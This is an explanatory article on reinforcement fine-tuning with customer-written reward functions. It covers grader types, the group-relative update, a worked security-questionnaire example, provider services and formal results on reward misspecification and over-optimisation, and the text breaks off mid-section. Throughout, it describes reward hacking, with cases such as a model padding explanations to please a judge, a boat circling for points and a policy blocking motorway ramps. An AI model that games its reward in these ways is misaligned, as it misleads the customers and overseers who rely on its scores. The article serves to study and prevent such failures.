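# Customer-written reward functions in reinforcement fine-tuning and how they go wrong

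## How a customer's reward function trains a model

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains an existing language model further. The model answers a set of questions, a program or a second model scores each answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward. AI developers use it on their own models before release. Since 2025, several have also sold it as a service to companies that want a model for a narrow job, and these customers decide what earns a high score.

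In supervised fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, the customer supplies an answer to every question and the model learns to imitate those answers. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes a method that replaces the supplied answers with a "programmable grader" that scores whatever the model produces. OpenAI recommends the method for tasks that need expert reasoning, such as diagnosing a patient from their history or finding relevant passages in case law, and only where qualified experts would agree on the answer.

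A reward function, which OpenAI calls a grader, turns a model's answer into a number during training. A custom reward is a reward function that the customer writes. The intended goal is what the customer wants from the model, such as correct advice in a form that a busy colleague can use, and it can be hard to put into a formula. Training uses only the reward function's numbers, and it changes the model to produce more of whatever scored high. Where the function differs from the goal, the model learns to produce what the function rewards.

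### From question to update

A job starts with a file of questions. In OpenAI's format, each row holds a message for the model to answer and any extra fields the reward function needs, such as a reference answer. These extra fields go only to the reward function. OpenAI suggests starting with a trial of several dozen to a few hundred rows and accepts up to 50,000. A second file holds validation questions, which the platform uses only to measure progress.

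The platform then takes a batch of questions, generates several answers to each from the model, and runs the reward function on every answer. It adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the answers that scored well more likely. Each answer is generated partly by chance, so the answers to one question differ, and the method depends on those differences. The slightly altered model then answers the next batch, and the cycle repeats until the data run out or the customer stops the job at a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from that point in the training.

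OpenAI has published a log from a real job with 20 steps. In step 10, which took about twelve minutes, the model produced about 500 answers and another language model, called a judge model, scored them. At that rate, the whole job produces around 10,000 scored answers. Few customers will read more than a sample, so the reward function is the only check on most answers.

OpenAI describes its update only as a policy-gradient method, which is a family of algorithms that raise or lower the probability of an output according to the reward it earned. A widely used member of the family is the group-relative update, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. OpenAI's own version may differ, but the group-relative arithmetic is short and shows what a custom reward does to a model. Each answer gets a weight:

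weight = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers to one question score 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.625, so they deviate from it by +0.375, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.28, gives weights of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then pushes up the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the best answer, does the same a third as strongly for the second, and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the other two. The answer that scored 0.5 becomes less likely even though it earned half marks, because the weights depend only on how scores compare within the group, and 0.5 is below the group's mean.

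The scale of the scores doesn't affect the weights. Four answers with scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 get the same weights as the four above. If a judge model's scores for the same answer vary by a hundredth between readings, that noise can affect training as much as the difference between a fully correct answer and a mostly wrong one. Some later versions of the algorithm leave out the division by the standard deviation, which weakens the effect.

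If every answer gets the same score, each deviation from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing. This fits two of OpenAI's conditions for customers: reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model that never succeeds at the task, or one that already gets the maximum score. Between those extremes, a rare success gets a large weight. When one answer in four passes a pass-or-fail test, it gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. When one in eight passes, the success gets +2.65. The weight is the same whether the rare answer solved the problem or passed because of a flaw in the test.

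Training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, including its unsound parts. The models that OpenAI offers for this training are reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the update reinforces that reasoning too. When a model guesses correctly, the update therefore strengthens the faulty reasoning behind the guess. For this reason, OpenAI asks customers to make tasks hard to guess, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Many training set-ups apply a KL penalty, which reduces the reward more as the model's answers become less like those of the starting model.

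### The forms of a custom reward

Providers offer much the same types of reward function. OpenAI's *Graders* lists text matching, text similarity, Python code, judge models and combinations of these. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists nearly the same options for customers of its Foundry platform.

Text matching compares the answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. It suits questions whose answer is the name of a city, or yes or no. The customer can test for exact equality, which rejects "Yes" when the reference is "yes", or for containment, which accepts any answer that includes the reference, even one that lists every option. In an example OpenAI gives from tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software, an exact match gives no credit to a model that submits 1 when the reference has 1.0.

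Similarity measures give partial credit according to how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. One of them, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. If the reference is "Data is encrypted in transit", the answer "Data is not encrypted in transit" contains all five words and adds one, so it scores about 0.91 out of 1 on the usual version. The answer "TLS protects traffic between client and server" means nearly the same as the reference but shares no words with it, so it scores 0. Such measures take little compute and give repeatable scores, but a customer who uses them where a negation can change an answer's meaning will reward wrong answers.

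Python code is the most flexible form that doesn't use a second model. The customer writes a function that takes the model's answer and the extra fields of the data row and returns a number. The function can parse a database query, compare two chemical structures, or check that a document follows a schema. Both companies run the code in a closed environment with a two-minute limit and no network access, so it cannot access the customer's live systems. Microsoft also has an option in private preview that sends each answer to a server the customer chooses. If the function crashes on an answer, OpenAI's platform gives that answer a score of 0, even if it was right.

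For open-ended text, the customer can write instructions for a judge model. These often include a rubric, which lists the criteria for scoring an answer, and may include a reference answer and scored examples. The judge returns a score and short reasoning steps. OpenAI recommends first testing the judge on answers of known quality to confirm that it ranks them as human experts do. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to try deterministic reward functions first, because they always give the same answer the same score, and to use a judge when a simple check can't assess the quality of a summary or a chain of reasoning. It suggests a cheap judge for early trials and a stronger one later. Switching judges changes the reward function, even if the instructions stay the same.

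A mixture combines several scores in an arithmetic formula. OpenAI's example averages an approximate comparison of names with an exact comparison of email addresses, so an answer with the wrong address scores at most 0.5. The formula can also multiply the scores or take the smallest, and the choice of formula determines whether a high score on one part of the answer can make up for failure on another.

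OpenAI and Microsoft give slightly different design advice. OpenAI recommends a smooth score that rises gradually as answers improve, while Microsoft recommends the simplest check that works, which is often pass or fail. The group-relative formula gives a reason for each. A coarse score leaves many groups tied, and a group whose answers all receive the same score contributes nothing to training. A finer score from a judge breaks these ties, but the differences it introduces are sometimes noise.

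### A security questionnaire as a worked example

OpenAI's guide contains one complete custom reward. A fictional company, Copernicus, wants a model that answers questions about its security practices from an internal policy document. The model must return two fields. The first is a label: "yes", "no" or "needs review". The second is a text that briefly explains the label on the basis of the policy. The reward is

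0.5 × label score + 0.5 × explanation score

The label score depends on whether the model's label exactly matches a reference label. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gives the explanation score. Its instructions contain the whole policy, a reference explanation, the explanation to score, and a rubric. The rubric has five levels, from 0 for an explanation that is wrong, invented or irrelevant to 1 for one that is factually correct and fully in line with the policy.

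One of the sample questions is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The policy covers encryption only for stored data, so the correct label is "needs review". The judge's instructions include scored examples of explanations for this question. Confirming that stored data is encrypted and requesting a review of the rest earns 1.0, while claiming encryption both in transit and at rest earns 0.5, as partially correct. If the judge follows these examples, the possible combinations give the scores calculated above.

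| Answer | Label | Explanation | Label score | Judge's mark | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | needs review | Stored data encrypted; transit needs a review | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | needs review | Data encrypted in transit and at rest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| C | yes | Stored data encrypted; transit needs a review | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| D | yes | Data encrypted in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.34 |

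Answer B contradicts itself because its label indicates that a review is needed, while its explanation gives an assurance that the policy doesn't support. The update still makes B more likely because the matching program receives only the label and the judge receives only the explanation, so neither can detect the contradiction.

Further training may correct this. A scores higher than B, so once the model produces mostly answers like A, B falls below the group average and gets a negative weight. In a group with three As and one B, B's weight is −1.73. A flaw in the reward does lasting damage when a poor answer can score as well as a good one or better, and the questionnaire reward also allows this.

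Length is the clearest example. Copernicus wants a brief explanation, but the rubric has no criterion for brevity, and one of the marked examples deducts a quarter of the mark from a short, correct statement about data protection law because it doesn't say where customers can find the compliance reports. An explanation that copied a page of true sentences from the policy would not violate any of the criteria for full marks. A trial run would show whether GPT-4o gives such an explanation 1.0. If it does, the long explanation would tie with the concise one that the company wanted.

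The judge's instructions also omit the question. The judge can compare an explanation with the policy and the reference explanation, but it can only infer the question from the reference. This is harder when the reference is short. When the question is whether the company holds SOC 2, ISO 27001 or similar certification, the reference explanation mentions only SOC 2, a common security audit standard. The judge would have little basis for distinguishing an answer that ignored ISO 27001 from one that dealt with it correctly.

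The sample rows also leave out information the model needs. They give the model being trained only the question and put the policy in the judge's instructions. A model trained on those rows could earn full marks only by making claims about Copernicus that happened to match a document it couldn't see. Training would reward lucky claims until the model had learned the policy by trial and error, and the model would keep giving the old answers after the company changed its policy. OpenAI labels the rows as illustrative, and a customer running a real job would presumably include the policy in the question. As written, the rows fail OpenAI's own test for a suitable task, which is that experts with the same information as the model should reach the same answer.

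### Misspecification, hacking and over-optimisation

Writers on the subject often use these terms loosely, and the questionnaire helps to separate them.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and the intended goal, such as the missing criterion for brevity. It exists as soon as the customer has written the rubric, so a careful reader can find it before any training.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the trained model a high reward without serving the intended goal. It would be reward hacking if the model learned to fill the explanation field with every true sentence in the policy and the judge rewarded this. OpenAI says a model that has hacked its grader can be recognised because it scores well with the judge model but badly with human experts. Microsoft gives the example of a tool call that has the wrong meaning but still passes a pattern check. The model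 doesn't have to plan any of this, because the update reinforces such answers when they turn up by chance in some groups and score above the group's mean.

A misspecified reward does not always lead to hacking. For example, the exact match on the label gives 0 to "Yes" because of the capital letter, although Copernicus would probably accept that answer. This mismatch wastes some of the training on capitalization, but it offers no shortcut to a high reward. Some other mismatches stay harmless because the starting model never produces the answers that would exploit them.

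Over-optimisation means continuing to train after a rising reward has stopped bringing better results on the intended goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the security staff at Copernicus would accept 60 in 100 answers from the starting model, 80 after ten steps and 70 after twenty, while the mean reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.85. The last ten steps are over-optimisation, although the reward curve has no turning point. A customer could have used the same misspecified reward, stopped at step ten and had a better model than the one it started with.

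The score on validation questions is not enough to tell whether a model has reached that stage, because it comes from the same reward function. It can reveal overfitting, in which the model does well on the training questions and poorly on new ones. Microsoft's documentation treats a wide gap between the training and validation scores as a sign of possible hacking. But a trick that works on any question, such as writing a longer explanation, raises both scores, so the gap stays small. To find such a trick, someone has to judge the answers by another standard. Researchers often use a reference judge, a stronger or independent model that rates the quality of the answers and is not used in training.

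### Where a mismatch comes from

Sometimes the reward leaves out something the customer wants. The questionnaire reward, for example, omits brevity and agreement between the two fields. The best-known case predates language-model services. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

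A reward can also include everything relevant but weight it wrongly. If the model asks for a needless review, a Copernicus employee spends only a few minutes on it, but an unfounded "yes" about encryption could end up in a contract. Both mistakes get a label score of 0. A wrong label also loses only half the reward, and the model can still earn the other half with a good explanation.

The customer could multiply the two scores instead of averaging them. In the example, the rewards for A, B, C and D would then be 1.0, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the weights about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. An answer with the wrong label would no longer get credit for a good explanation, but B, which contradicts itself, would still gain probability. Neither score measures whether the label and explanation agree, so the customer can't fix this by combining the scores differently.

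In other cases the reward includes the right quality but measures it badly. For example, it may use word overlap to measure meaning, or require an exact match that treats 1 and 1.0 as different answers. The error in the questionnaire is subtler. Its rubric gives 0 to explanations that invent policy details, but the marked example gives 0.5 to the unsupported claim of encryption in transit. A vaguer statement, that encryption protects all data, gets 0.25. A judge that followed the examples would score a specific unsupported assurance higher than a vague one, although the specific one does more harm in this task. The customer gave accuracy half the weight, but the reward measures it wrongly where it matters most.

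The same fault can be described in more than one way. For example, if the judge isn't given the question, that could count as an omission or as poor measurement of relevance. The remedy matters more than the description. Something missing needs a new criterion, wrong proportions need a new formula, and a poor measure needs to be replaced with a better one.

### Who offers the service

OpenAI published the most detailed public instructions for custom rewards, but it is now phasing out its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, according to its notices to developers. On 2 July it closed the service to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027, and their existing models will stay available until OpenAI retires the base models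 they are built on.

Reinforcement fine-tuning probably became unavailable before January, when customers who can still start fine-tuning jobs lose that right. OpenAI supports the method only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. A notice dated 22 April 2026 in OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By November, OpenAI had removed o4-mini from its list of upcoming shutdowns, as one would expect if the shutdown happened on schedule. The shutdown is likely but not explicitly confirmed, because OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for October or November announcing it or a postponement. If it happened, these customers have no model they can use for a new reinforcement fine-tuning job.

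OpenAI allows nine models as judges in its fine-tuning service, and has also scheduled all nine for removal from its API between 23 October 2026 and 14 January 2027. Once a judge is removed, a customer who trained a model against it can't run the same reward again, for instance to find out which kinds of answer it scored highly.

Microsoft sells training on OpenAI's models through Foundry and has continued to extend the service. In April 2026 it made o4-mini training available from 13 regions and added three GPT-4.1 models as judges. In May, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available with restricted access, which in practice means by invitation. Microsoft's June 2026 documentation lists only o4-mini and GPT-5 for reinforcement fine-tuning. A job pauses automatically when its costs reach $5,000, and the customer can then use the latest checkpoint or pay to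 continue.

Microsoft is also ending the o4-mini half of that offer. Under its June 2026 schedule, the base model retires on 16 October 2026, and new customers lose access to training on that date. Existing customers can train the model until at least 16 April 2027 and run their trained versions until 16 October 2027. If Microsoft has kept to the schedule, new customers can now use the service only if they are invited to train GPT-5.

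Amazon offers reinforcement fine-tuning in Bedrock, its service for running and adapting models from several developers. A customer can supply the reward as code, which Bedrock runs through Lambda, Amazon's service for executing small programs on demand, or as instructions for a judge model. Nova Forge, Amazon's programme for companies that build their own versions of its Nova models, also lets the reward function score a whole conversation or a sequence of actions, such as a search followed by a booking. This suits tasks in which no single message is right or wrong by itself, but it makes the training update less precise because one final score applies to every step.

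Other services train open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, introduced one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker provides a few basic operations, such as drawing answers from a model, computing an update and applying it, and runs them on its own hardware. The customer writes the loop that connects these operations. The reward function runs as code on the customer's side, so it isn't limited to a provider's menu of graders and can call any program, database or judge model the customer can access. The customer also decides how many answers to draw per question, how to turn scores into the weight each answer gets in the update, whether to apply a KL penalty and when to stop.

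## What the mathematics says about imperfect rewards

Almost any reward a customer writes will differ a little from the intended goal. Several research groups have worked out how closely the two must agree for training to be safe, and what happens in the limit when they don't agree closely enough. Their theorems describe idealised training, so each applies to a customer's job only as far as its assumptions hold there.

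### When a better score can mean a worse model

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions over a set of policies. A policy is a rule that fixes the probability of every action in every situation. For a language model that answers single questions, it is the probability of every answer to every question. The value of a policy, written J, is the average total reward it earns. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, A and B, for which

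J₁(A) < J₁(B) and J₂(A) > J₂(B)

Moving from A to B then raises the score under the first function and lowers it under the second. If the set contains no such pair, the functions are unhackable. For a customer, the first function is the reward and the second is a perfect measure of the intended goal, which nobody has written down.

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if the two are equivalent, meaning they put all the policies in the same order. It is also unhackable if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value and so can't contradict the other. A customer would like a non-trivial reward that is simpler than the goal but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues prove that no such reward exists if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar probabilities.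 On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable must be equivalent. The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It assumes nothing about how the environment responds.

For single answers, equivalence requires the reward to equal the true value multiplied by a positive constant, plus an offset that may differ between questions. A reward that ranks every answer correctly can still fail this test. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 to the customer, a partial answer 0.6 and a wrong answer 0, while the reward gives them 1, 0.4 and 0. A model that always gives partial answers is worth 0.6 to the customer but scores 0.4. A model that gives full answers half the time and wrong answers otherwise is worth 0.5 and scores 0.5. The second model scores higher, although the customer would prefer the first. To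 pass the test, the five marks in the Copernicus rubric would have to match the company's valuation of partly correct explanations exactly.

The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights, called visit counts, record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward function therefore has one direction in the space of visit counts along which value rises fastest. If two functions have different directions, some step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies contains such a step, and the policies at its two ends form a hackable pair. If the directions are the same, no such step exists, and the functions rank all policies the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem by comparing the slopes of the two value functions at each policy.

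Narrowing the set of policies doesn't avoid this result if the smaller set still has some volume. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds for policies within a fixed margin of the highest possible reward, and for policies that are almost deterministic. It also holds for all policies within a fixed distance of the starting model, the sort of region a KL limit allows.

A finite set of policies is different because it contains only finitely many comparisons. Suppose we gradually rotate the reward function from the true goal towards one that reverses some comparison. Before any comparison reverses, we reach a function that makes two policies tie. That function differs from the goal but contradicts none of its rankings. Skalse and colleagues concluded that every finite set with at least two distinguishable policies has a non-trivial, non-equivalent reward of this kind. *Imperfect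 World Models are Exploitable* adds that their proof works only if the visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, a non-trivial reward must either agree with the goal on every comparison or reverse every one.

In an example of the finite case, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a higher score requires cleaning at least one more of those rooms, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers the second result.

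Fine-tuning fits neither case perfectly. Training makes small changes to a model that answers partly at random, which resembles the open set. But a model has far fewer weights than there are possible question-answer pairs, so the policies it can reach don't fill an open set and the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. The argument about directions still applies locally. If any small change to the weights raises the reward and lowers the true value, the pair is hackable, and it would be a coincidence if no such change existed.

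At the end of a job, the customer chooses from a handful of checkpoints, so the finite result applies. It guarantees that some imperfect rewards would rank the checkpoints without a reversal, but the customer's reward may not be one of them. With so few checkpoints, the customer can ask experts to assess each one and look for reversals directly.

### Where training with a KL penalty ends up

Hackability concerns which pairs of policies exist. To find out which policy training favours, one needs the quantity it maximises, which with a KL penalty is

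mean reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises this quantity:

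new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In their Bayesian reading, the starting model is the prior belief and exp(reward / β) is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the derivation line by line. If the right-hand side of the formula is called the target, the objective rearranges to

β × log Z − β × KL divergence from the target

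Training can't change the first term. The second term is at most zero and equals zero only when the trained model matches the target, so the target is the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula holds for rewards learned from human preferences and for automatic checks of correctness. It therefore applies to both Python code and judge models.

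For example, suppose the starting model gives three kinds of answer. Correct answers get a reward of 0.8, perhaps because the judge model marks them down slightly for terseness. Gaming answers, which exploit a flaw in the reward, get 1.0, and poor answers get 0.3. At β = 0.2, the multipliers exp(reward / β) are about 54.6, 148.4 and 4.5. Each kind's new share is its starting share times its multiplier, divided by the sum of these products across all three kinds.

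| Kind of answer | Reward | Starting share | Share at β = 0.2 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 30% | 78% | 35% |
| Gaming | 1.0 | 1% | 7% | 65% |
| Poor | 0.3 | 69% | 15% | almost 0% |
| Mean reward | | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

As the penalty weight β decreases, the mean reward keeps rising, but the share of correct answers rises and then falls. A kind of answer gains share only while its reward is above the current mean. At first, poor answers keep the mean low, so correct answers gain share. Their share peaks at 83 per cent when β is about 0.136, where the mean reward reaches 0.8, the reward for a correct answer. Reducing β further leads to over-optimisation, because correct answers then score below the mean and gaming answers displace them.

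The ratio of gaming to correct answers is 1/30 × exp(0.2 / β). The effect of the gaming answer's advantage depends on its size relative to β, so an advantage of 0.2 that is harmless under a strong penalty can make gaming answers dominate under a weak one. Rarity offers some protection. If gaming answers had started at one in a million, their share at β = 0.05 would be only about 0.02 per cent.

If gaming answers instead earned 0.8, the same as correct ones, the ratio would stay at one to thirty for every β. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flawed reward that scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. At the optimum, this tie would neither increase nor reduce the proportion of fabricated arguments relative to valid proofs.

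The formula describes training that has run to completion on a model that can represent any mixture of answers. A 20-step job will usually end before that point. The group-relative update also rescales the scores, so a given β doesn't have quite the same effect as in the formula. Without a KL penalty, the optimum in this case consists entirely of gaming answers, and only stopping early keeps the model from reaching it. How much the penalty protects real jobs has to be tested in trials.

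### Qualities that the reward leaves out

In the invented case, the reward gives a bad answer the top score. Omitting a quality from the reward can also do less obvious damage, because improving the rewarded qualities may reduce the omitted one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The reward covers only some of the attributes.

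The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of these four quantities, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the two omitted attributes start at 7 each (invented values), so overall value is 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, overall value rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. By then the reward has risen from 2 to 10. It can still rise to about 14.1, when the two omitted attributes reach zero, but overall value is then also about 14.1, less than at the start.

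Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large under four conditions. First, pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of value must form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Third, the reward must increase strictly with every attribute it covers. Fourth, the system must keep optimising until the reward approaches its highest possible value.

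Nearly every customer's reward omits something, but the omitted quality doesn't always compete with the scored ones. At Copernicus, a fuller explanation is necessarily less brief. A tool call in the correct format, however, need not be less accurate. A cap on answer length also limits how much brevity can be lost, and few customers will train until the reward stops rising. Most customers therefore can't use the theorem to estimate the size of the loss, but it does suggest which qualities to watch, namely those the model can sacrifice for a higher score.

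In the same model, any increase in the reward near the starting point can still be a real gain. This holds if the reward covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and the system doesn't waste the resources it takes from the other attributes. Further away, the person has to reconsider which attributes to include. This favors short training runs, with the customer reviewing the reward between them.

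### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail altogether if the error in the reward is occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true value and an error. Their result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases.

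With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high mean reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, and still be no more useful. Suppose the starting model scores above t with probability 1/t³. A second policy gives such answers with probability 10/t instead, which adds roughly 10 or more to the mean reward, whatever t is. At t = 1,000, it gives them 1 per cent of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The KL penalty is then tiny, and nearly all the other answers are as before. If the probability of scoring above t fell exponentially, as exp(−t), the divergence would stay near 10, so the policy couldn't get the same gain while staying close to the starting model.

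Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, so a customer whose scores lie between 0 and 1 is safe from it. Changing the model's behaviour on 1 per cent of answers can raise the mean reward by at most 0.01. More generally, a standard inequality limits the change in the mean to the square root of half the KL divergence, so a model with a divergence of 0.02 can gain at most 0.1.

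Some custom rewards have no such bound. Code might return a trade's profit or a program's speedup, and a single accounting or timing error could produce a score in the millions. Clipping removes the extreme score, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can create a new mismatch. With clipped rewards, a trading system is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Dividing by the standard deviation in the group-relative update has a similar effect. In a group of eight, even an absurd score gets no more weight than a lone pass. The absurd score also makes the other seven almost identical after division, so the model learns little from the group except to repeat the answer that triggered the error.

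Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models (models trained to predict human preferences). In one test, they scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores but found none that would make the trick worthwhile. The evidence covers only two models, and the search could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

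Kwa and colleagues also prove a more favourable result under stronger assumptions. If true value has no upper limit, neither value nor error is heavy-tailed, and the two are independent, true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The result can fail without independence. In their counterexample, errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among middling answers. The highest scores then belong mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, and strong optimisation selects those. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails, but they think dependence of this sort explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall during optimisation in 2023. A customer's judge model could easily err in the same way, for instance by overrating fluent answers of average quality. Bounding the scores doesn't prevent this, since gaming answers took over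 in the invented case even though every score was between 0 and 1.

### Rewards that track the goal at the start

Customers usually choose a reward because it seems to agree with their own judgement on typical answers. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this agreement as a positive correlation, r, between the reward and the true value across the starting model's behaviour. They call such a reward hackable if maximising it gives a policy with a lower true value than the starting model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, who call a reward hackable if it and the true value rank even one pair of policies in opposite order.

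A correlation between the reward and the real goal guarantees little by itself. In a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, higher average speed correlated with shorter journeys as long as cars behaved like human drivers. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the main road sped up, but the cars on the ramps never arrived. Training had moved the system into situations that human drivers almost never create, where higher average speed no longer meant shorter journeys.

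Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true value:

true gain ÷ σ(true) ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [reward gain ÷ σ(reward) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The σ terms are standard deviations among the starting model's answers. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its old probability, taken over the trained model's answers, minus 1. It penalises large departures from the starting model much more heavily than KL divergence does, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. For an answer that has become 65 times as likely, the ratio is 65 and its natural logarithm is 4.2.

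In the invented case, the bound is close to the true improvement. If a correct answer is worth 1 and any other answer 0, the correlation between reward and value in the starting model is 0.96, which most customers would take as proof that the reward is good. At β = 0.2, the bound guarantees that the share of correct answers rises by at least 40 percentage points, and the true rise is 48. At β = 0.05, it guarantees 5.4 points, and the true rise is 5.5. With no penalty, correct answers vanish, so the reward is hackable despite the high correlation.

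To use the bound, a customer has to estimate the correlation, for example by asking experts to mark a sample of the starting model's answers. That sample may miss the rare gaming answers. In the invented case, a random sample of 200 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none. It would then consist only of correct answers at 0.8 and poor ones at 0.3, so the estimated correlation would be 1, and the formula that Laidlaw and colleagues give would set the strength of the penalty to zero. If only one answer in a thousand were gaming, 82 per cent of samples would lead to the same error. The assumption of a positive correlation is therefore easy to satisfy, but the exact value depends on answers that a customer is unlikely to see. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the goal,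 but someone must still decide how much correlation is sufficient.

Comparing the probabilities of answers is enough when a reward scores single answers, but when it scores a sequence of actions, as Amazon allows, small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step produced blood glucose far outside the healthy range. For sequences, Laidlaw and colleagues measure the divergence over the situations the system reaches as well as the actions it takes. They prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can give a comparable guarantee.

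### How often training finds the gap

None of these results gives the probability that a particular job will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that a hackable reward may still produce a policy that does good. In the example of full, partial and wrong answers, the reward and the goal disagree about some mixtures, but the best policy under both is to always give full answers. The disagreement would therefore do no harm if the model could learn that policy.

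Skalse and colleagues add that some disagreements between reward and true value hardly matter because training is unlikely to encounter them. For example, their definition counts a complex behaviour with a low reward and a high true value, although a model learning to raise its reward would probably never discover it. Their theory can't give the probability that a reward will be hacked, because it makes no assumption about which policies training tends to pass through.

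The number of answers in a job also matters. At about 500 answers per step, as in OpenAI's published log, a model that games the reward in 1 per cent of its answers would produce about five such answers in the first step, and the update could start reinforcing them immediately. If the model gamed the reward once in a million answers, and training didn't change that rate, the whole job of 10,000 answers would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one. The KL formula leaves this out, because it gives every possible answer its final share as though training had tried them all. The starting rate depends on the model, the questions and the flaw in the reward, and researchers can only find it by sampling answers and running the training.

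## Experiments with rubrics and judge models as the reward

Researchers who study these rewards train a model on one score and, at each checkpoint, grade its answers with a reference judge not used in training. If only the training score rises, the model is learning to raise that score without improving its answers by the reference judge's standard. Experts are too slow and expensive to grade tens of thousands of answers, so the reference judge is usually another language model, and its errors limit what the experiment can establish.

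### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design to trace over-optimisation from start to finish. Their rewards came from reward models, which predict human preferences. In place of human opinion, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights), whose outputs they called the gold standard. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

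They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold scores:

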